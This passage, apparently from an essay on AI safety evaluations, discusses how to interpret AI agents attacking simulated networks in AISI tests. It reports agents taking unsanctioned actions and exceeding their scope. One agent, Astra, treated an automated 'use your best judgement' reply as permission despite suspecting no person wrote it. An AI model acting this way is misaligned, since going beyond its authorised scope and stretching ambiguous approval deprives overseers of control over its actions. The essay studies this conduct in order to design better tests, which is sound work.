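| It also wants to avoid harming outsiders, and believes they are real | 4 | −43 |
| It also wants to avoid harming outsiders, and knows they are simulated | 4 | 7 |

An agent of the first kind serves its own end well by attacking. If wisdom is just instrumental rationality with an accurate world model, this agent may be perfectly wise, so its attack is no evidence against the claim that capable agents become wise automatically. If wisdom also requires good ends, the attack shows that an agent can be capable without being wise. An agent of the second kind that attacks has failed by its own standards, which is evidence against the claim on either view of wisdom. An agent of the third kind has acted unwisely only if it also cares about following its instructions.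 A count of completed attacks would not distinguish the three.

Unclear instructions add to the difficulty. In AISI tests in July, Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into a simulated network. OpenAI notes that the agents had internet access but had not been told explicitly how they could use it. An employee in that position might honestly have misunderstood what her employer wanted. But unclear instructions cannot fully explain the September results. Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope.

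Astra asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, so it seems to have given authorisation some weight. But it sometimes treated the automated reply, "use your best judgement", as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written it. Astra may have wanted to stay within its authority and deceived itself about the reply, or training may have taught it to ask without making it care about the answer. An unambiguous refusal would be a better test, because an agent that cared about authorisation would stop, while one that wanted only to finish the task would continue whenever it expected to get away with it.
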